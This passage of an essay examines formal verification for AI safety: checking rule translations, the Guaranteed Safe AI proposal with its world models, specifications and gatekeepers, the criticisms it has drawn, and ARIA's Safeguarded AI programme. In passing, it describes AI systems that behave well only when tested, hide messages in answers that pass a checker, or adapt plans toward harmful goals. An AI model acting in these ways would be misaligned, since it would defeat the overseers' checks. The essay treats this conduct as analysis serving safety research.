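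Test cases can expose this mistake. A customer could enter the question "Can I correct the name by phone after a week?" and specify that the answer should be no. The draft doesn't imply that answer, so the test would reveal the missing half of the rule. AWS now generates test questions and answers automatically, as it announced in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). This saves work, but the tests, whether written by people or generated, catch only the mistakes they cover.

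Another approach is to compare several drafts. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which several generators each write a formula for a rule about a sequence of events. Software finds where the formulas differ in meaning, and the generators use this to agree on a final version. The system got 96.4 per cent of formulas right on one strict test set and 100 per cent on another. But its developers had first removed almost half of the original benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, and policies in use are rarely free of these. With driving laws, the main obstacle was a lack of suitable terms for the basic facts. Drafts can also agree because every generator has misread the sentence in the same way.

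Developers can ask another language model to judge whether a formula matches its source, but these judges make mistakes. The best one in the *ReForm* study was wrong about 14 per cent of the time. In *Sage* (2026), an automated judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.1 per cent of 45 translations that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

The remaining check is human review, which both VIRF and AWS rely on. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, the reviewers were right 39 per cent of the time. With a plain-language summary that software had checked against the policy, they were right 93 per cent of the time. A kitchen rule is usually simpler than an access policy, so VIRF's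 experts probably did better than 39 per cent. But a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a rule is correct unless someone has measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Extracting rules and deriving them

Most of these systems extract rules from documents rather than deriving them from a theory. VIRF's rule that hot oil containing water is dangerous can be traced to a source, but it is still a surface rule, because it leaves out that the water turns to steam and throws the oil out of the pan. Someone who knows this can work out that ice-covered chips are dangerous in hot oil too, while VIRF would need another statement connecting ice with water. Citing the source shows who gave the warning but doesn't explain why it was needed, which XPLAIN could do.

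This matters less for Automated Reasoning checks, since a company's policy has no deeper theory behind it. The customer needs only a faithful translation, as long as the policy is the right one.

VIRF can derive that a particular screwdriver is a hazard, even if no document mentions screwdrivers, by combining a rule about conductive objects near live appliances with the fact that a screwdriver is metal. XPLAIN combined general principles with facts in much the same way. But VIRF's general rules are themselves warnings, and it has no theory of electricity to derive them from.

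*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the robot scientist Adam, which came much closer to working from a theory. Its builders represented background knowledge about yeast, along with competing hypotheses, in logic. Adam chose experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. It could therefore test its theory against the world, which is not possible by checking a rule against a document. But Adam dates from the 2000s, before language models could draft such knowledge. Language models might now help write the theory as well, as some proposals for AI-built world models assume, but experiments would still have to show whether it was true.

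## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to model the world an AI acts in

About 40 documents were enough to draft hazard rules for one simulated kitchen. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to do something similar for AI systems that might drive cars, give medical advice or plan how to stabilise the climate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful systems should have to show, using a mathematical model of a system's surroundings, that the system will stay within an agreed level of risk. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

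Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone can provide this assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and a capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the problem with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory, but bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without claiming to have proved that a bridge will stand.

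### A model, a limit and a proof

The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows, with evidence that other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model is a domain theory. If T is the world model, B the system's behaviour and S the specification, the strongest possible result is a proof that T ∧ B ⊨ S. Where nobody can find one, the verifier may still be able to prove a limit on the risk:

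P(the system violates S, according to T) ≤ p

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to choose p by collective deliberation.

The AI system's output can be checked without anyone understanding the system itself. Suppose the system proposes a schedule for charging a million electric cars overnight, along with a certificate, a mathematical argument meant to show that the schedule is safe. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the certificate and passes the schedule to the grid only if the check succeeds. The collision-avoidance researchers similarly used the equations of motion to test a table that nobody could read.

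A certificate can be far easier to check than to find. Consider a gambler with £1 who can't borrow and plays only fair games, stopping at £1,000. Fair games leave the gambler's money unchanged on average, so the chance of reaching £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If it were any higher, the gambler would end up with more than £1 on average. The same reasoning works for a power grid if someone can find a function V of the grid's state that meets three conditions:

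- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every dangerous state, such as a blackout.
- According to the world model, V never rises on average from one moment to the next.

If V is 0.001 now, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 0.001. Finding V may take an enormous search, but an AI system can do that, and the gatekeeper only has to confirm the three conditions. The third condition, however, depends on the world model. If the model omits something that can make V rise, there may be a blackout even though the mathematics is correct.

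An untrusted system might also send hidden messages through its answers, by choosing among several schedules that would all pass the check. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. A car that has to stop in time can illustrate these options.

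| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. | A network trained on recorded driving |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A network that predicts the next few seconds of video |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known models seriously enough | A program that proposes many models of braking, with the textbook one among the likeliest |
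| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations for tyres and brakes that engineers have checked one by one |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model derived from the physics of rubber and asphalt |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. | A controller that never orders more than full braking, whatever happens around it |

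A sound abstraction, like Kuipers's simulator QSIM, leaves out nothing that could really happen but may produce false alarms.

One system can combine several levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Engineers can write the model by hand when the surroundings are simple or controlled, as they have for some aircraft controllers. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help write it. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read. Another method estimates the probability P(T | D) of each possible theory T given data D. The system then considers several theories instead of relying on one, which matters because learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, so researchers use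 approximations that improve with more computing power.

The guarantee should also become weaker when the model is doubtful. In the proposal's simplest example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it should do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system acts once a minute. The guarantee is about 87 per cent for a day, but only 36 per cent for a week. This is one reason developers might deploy a system for a limited time and shut it down unless they can verify it again. The formula also needs a value for ε, which comes from experience with the model rather than from the proof.

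Probabilities are especially hard to justify for human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The RSS driving rules treat the driver in front this way, since they allow for any braking up to b_max. But the longer the list, the less anyone can prove. For example, if a person might do anything with a kitchen knife, nobody could show that a household robot may safely hand one over.

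### How much the theory has to cover

By definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system needs a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. The amount of theory this requires varies greatly. In one of the proposal's examples, a language model translates software from the programming language C to Rust, and the world model consists of assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do.

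Another example is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, which would need a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that affect disease. KARDIO's builders modelled only the heart's electrical system, in a few descriptive terms, and cardiologists still didn't all agree that the model was correct. A "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes would need a model of how the climate responds to each scheme. Nobody has written a domain theory of that scope in a form that a verifier could use.

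The specification becomes harder to write too. Whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. If developers substitute something easier to measure, a powerful system may find ways to score well on it while still causing the harm they wanted to prevent. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI can help by finding cases where two draft specifications give different results.

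Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that a dangerous AI system would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. If such systems are possible, they argue, so are sufficiently accurate models.

This seems too quick. A guarantee has to cover every plan a system might try, but a system pursuing a harmful goal needs only one that works, and can adjust it along the way. People might also be unable to audit the system's own model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can accept this and still object to the word "guaranteed".

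### Can physics supply the model?

Andrew Dickson, one of these critics, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive such guarantees. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers who use them today make much weaker claims. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers formally checked the onboard software for internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

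Biology is much harder. One of the proposal's examples is a system for verifying that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus and a human body together over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even with perfect rules, a simulation would need to start from an accurate description of the body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

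Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, replied that physicists do know the relevant laws. The Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity describe everything in ordinary human experience, and fail only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes. Each branch of engineering has its own formal models, which experiments and calculations connect to that physics.

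Omohundro is probably right about the laws, but knowing them doesn't make them usable. Writing down the exact quantum state of n particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, but they often choose and check these by experimenting at the scale they are studying.

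The physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that even if scientists can reduce everything to simple laws, they may not be able to reconstruct the world from those laws. In one of his examples, the laws behind chemistry treat left-handed and right-handed molecules almost exactly alike, yet the sugars that living things make are nearly all of one kind. Nobody has deduced which kind from the laws, and an accident early in the history of life may have determined it. Societies are even further from physics. Whether a chatbot's answer will mislead voters depends on what they have read and whom they trust, which physics has no terms to describe.

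Level 4 therefore looks feasible for simple devices but not for cells or elections. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the "immense computational complexity" of such models. They suggest building them in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. Each layer would need a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the one below.

Omohundro has a better reply, which is that engineers can choose to build things they can verify. If DNA synthesis machines make only sequences on an approved list, nobody has to work out whether an arbitrary sequence is dangerous. The engineers have to prove only that the machine refuses everything else. This is a far smaller job, and it resembles Rushby's minimum competency requirements. But a biosafety board still has to decide what goes on the list, and it may approve something harmful. The proof also doesn't protect against machines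 built without the check.

It is also easier to prove that a program is secure than that it is harmless to everything else. A programmer may be able to prove that attackers can't take over the program. But the programmer would need a model of someone else's database, including its bugs, to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in it through a series of ordinary requests.

Dickson also raises a more practical difficulty. A buyer can check a proof about a synthesis machine but can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof or has hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann thinks cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could link the machine to the proof. These would reduce the need for inspections, but someone would then have to verify the hardware.

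### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs, put the central objection simply in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". People who doubted that the AI system was safe must now be convinced that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

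The objection goes back to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper, which discussed the false missile alarm at Thule. A proof relates a program to a specification, and both rest on the same simplified picture of the world. But the program acts in the real world, so the proof can't show whether its designers left something important out of that picture. The objection also applies to Level 4, because a proof that the world model follows from a more detailed model doesn't show whether the more detailed model leaves out something important. Such a proof is still a real gain if the more detailed model is well-tested physics, but the gain may be small if it is a theory of how people behave.

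One of Ammann's replies to this kind of criticism is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, biologists could rule out an infection without simulating a whole body. They could check whether any pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Ammann accepts that a ban based on this test would also block some useful gene therapies.

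This clever idea would require a much smaller calculation than the one Dickson describes, but it still works only if biologists can reliably predict how any two proteins interact. It also covers only viruses that infect human cells, while the proposal's specification for DNA synthesis includes toxic substances, which can harm people without infecting anything.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe anyone can find bounds that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. The driving rules have this problem even with simple physics, as in the earlier example of following distances on icy roads.

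Ammann also replies that checking can continue after deployment, with a monitor and a simpler backup controller like those for self-driving cars. The main controller then only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover it, rather than be safe indefinitely, so the verifier may need to look only a couple of steps ahead.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", but monitoring is still sensible engineering. A monitor is most useful when mistakes develop slowly, as when a store of goods runs down. It is much less useful when a single action is irreversible, such as releasing a pathogen or publishing a secret.

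Ammann also limits the proposal to fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It also doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

This concession makes the proposal more believable, but it exposes a mismatch that Hatfield-Dodds has complained about. Advocates tend to cite narrow, well-understood fields when they argue that the method is feasible, and general-purpose AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage any human or AI could do. That is plausible, but making the world harder to damage leaves open whether a general-purpose system is itself safe.

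### Computability

Some people object that verifying AI is mathematically impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to almost every question about what a program computes.

These theorems apply to procedures that must give the right answer for every program. A gatekeeper can instead reject any program that comes without a valid proof, including some safe ones. Programmers can also write their code so that a proof is easy to find. For example, a program always stops if every step finishes and every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds. The theorems therefore don't rule out systems that engineers design to be verified, though they mean that no gatekeeper can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one.

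Omohundro, by contrast, overstates what can be proved. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem, which concerns first-order logic, guarantees a proof of whatever follows from a given set of axioms. But a system might be safe because of a fact about the world that isn't in the axioms, and then its safety can't be proved from them.

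### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government and run by its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. According to ARIA, the original aim was to build a gatekeeper that would combine scientific world models with proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Some teams would design a language for writing world models, others would train AI to help write them, and others would test the result in the real world.

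The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams would work on applications. One Oxford team wanted AI agents to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries expected on Britain's grid. Power companies had avoided this kind of AI because it had no safety guarantees. Another team, working on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to build its models, so modelling a domain evidently still involves eliciting knowledge from the people who work in it.

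The programme then changed direction several times:

- In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have funded a new organisation to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.
- ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had proved this wrong.
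- By the end of April 2026 Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) relates.
- In May 2026 a new plan, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to software tools. It also said that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA attributes these decisions to the pace of AI and the growing threat of cyberattacks, and doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to model. But the new focus suits the method. People designed processors and programming languages and specified in detail how they should behave, so a domain theory of software is much easier to get than one of a hospital or a city.

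ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The languages have to handle systems that change continuously or involve chance, as well as uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Such languages could remove an obstacle, because engineers now use different notations for circuits, chemical processes and computer networks, but they would only give people a way to write a theory down.

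ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. In 2025, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. In October 2026, ARIA's description of the programme mentioned no finished gatekeeper for a physical system. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier called the whole approach vaporware, but hoped a demonstration would prove this wrong. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

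### Cheap proofs and untested models

Finding proofs used to look like the main obstacle, since specialists could spend years verifying one modest program. That has changed quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method can calculate the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

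AI can now write long proofs about working software too. Google DeepMind used agents to verify the code behind the encryption in Signal, a messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps:

1. The agents wrote a formal description of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way the Linux operating system runs a program.
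2. People and agents together drafted the specification of Signal's encryption, and the agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics behind it.
3. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matches the specification. They flagged about 1 per cent of the material for people to review.

The project took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. It found no new weaknesses in the parts it examined. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal, the proof failed because of security flaws that programmers had already found and fixed, which suggests the specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes.

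The description of the processor in step 1 is a small world model, and the proof depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can change the data in the row next to it. A proof doesn't account for this effect if the description of the memory leaves it out. A proof about Signal's code also doesn't stop a user from adding the wrong person to a group chat.

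VP ≠ VNP has no such gap because it is a statement about mathematics, with no outside world to match. A processor is an intermediate case, since its makers publish how it should behave and engineers can test millions of copies. A power grid full of AI agents is much harder to model, and a society that relies on those agents is harder still.

Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine these by identifying edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For models of the climate or of epidemics, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is close to the term Smith preferred in 1985.

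Scientists normally gain confidence in a model by comparing its predictions with many varied observations. That is difficult here because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn, powerful AI is likely to create situations with no precedent. Engineers had centuries of data on moving bodies before they used the equations of motion to check advice to pilots, but nobody has comparable data on how people, markets and other machines respond to AI systems more capable than any now in use.
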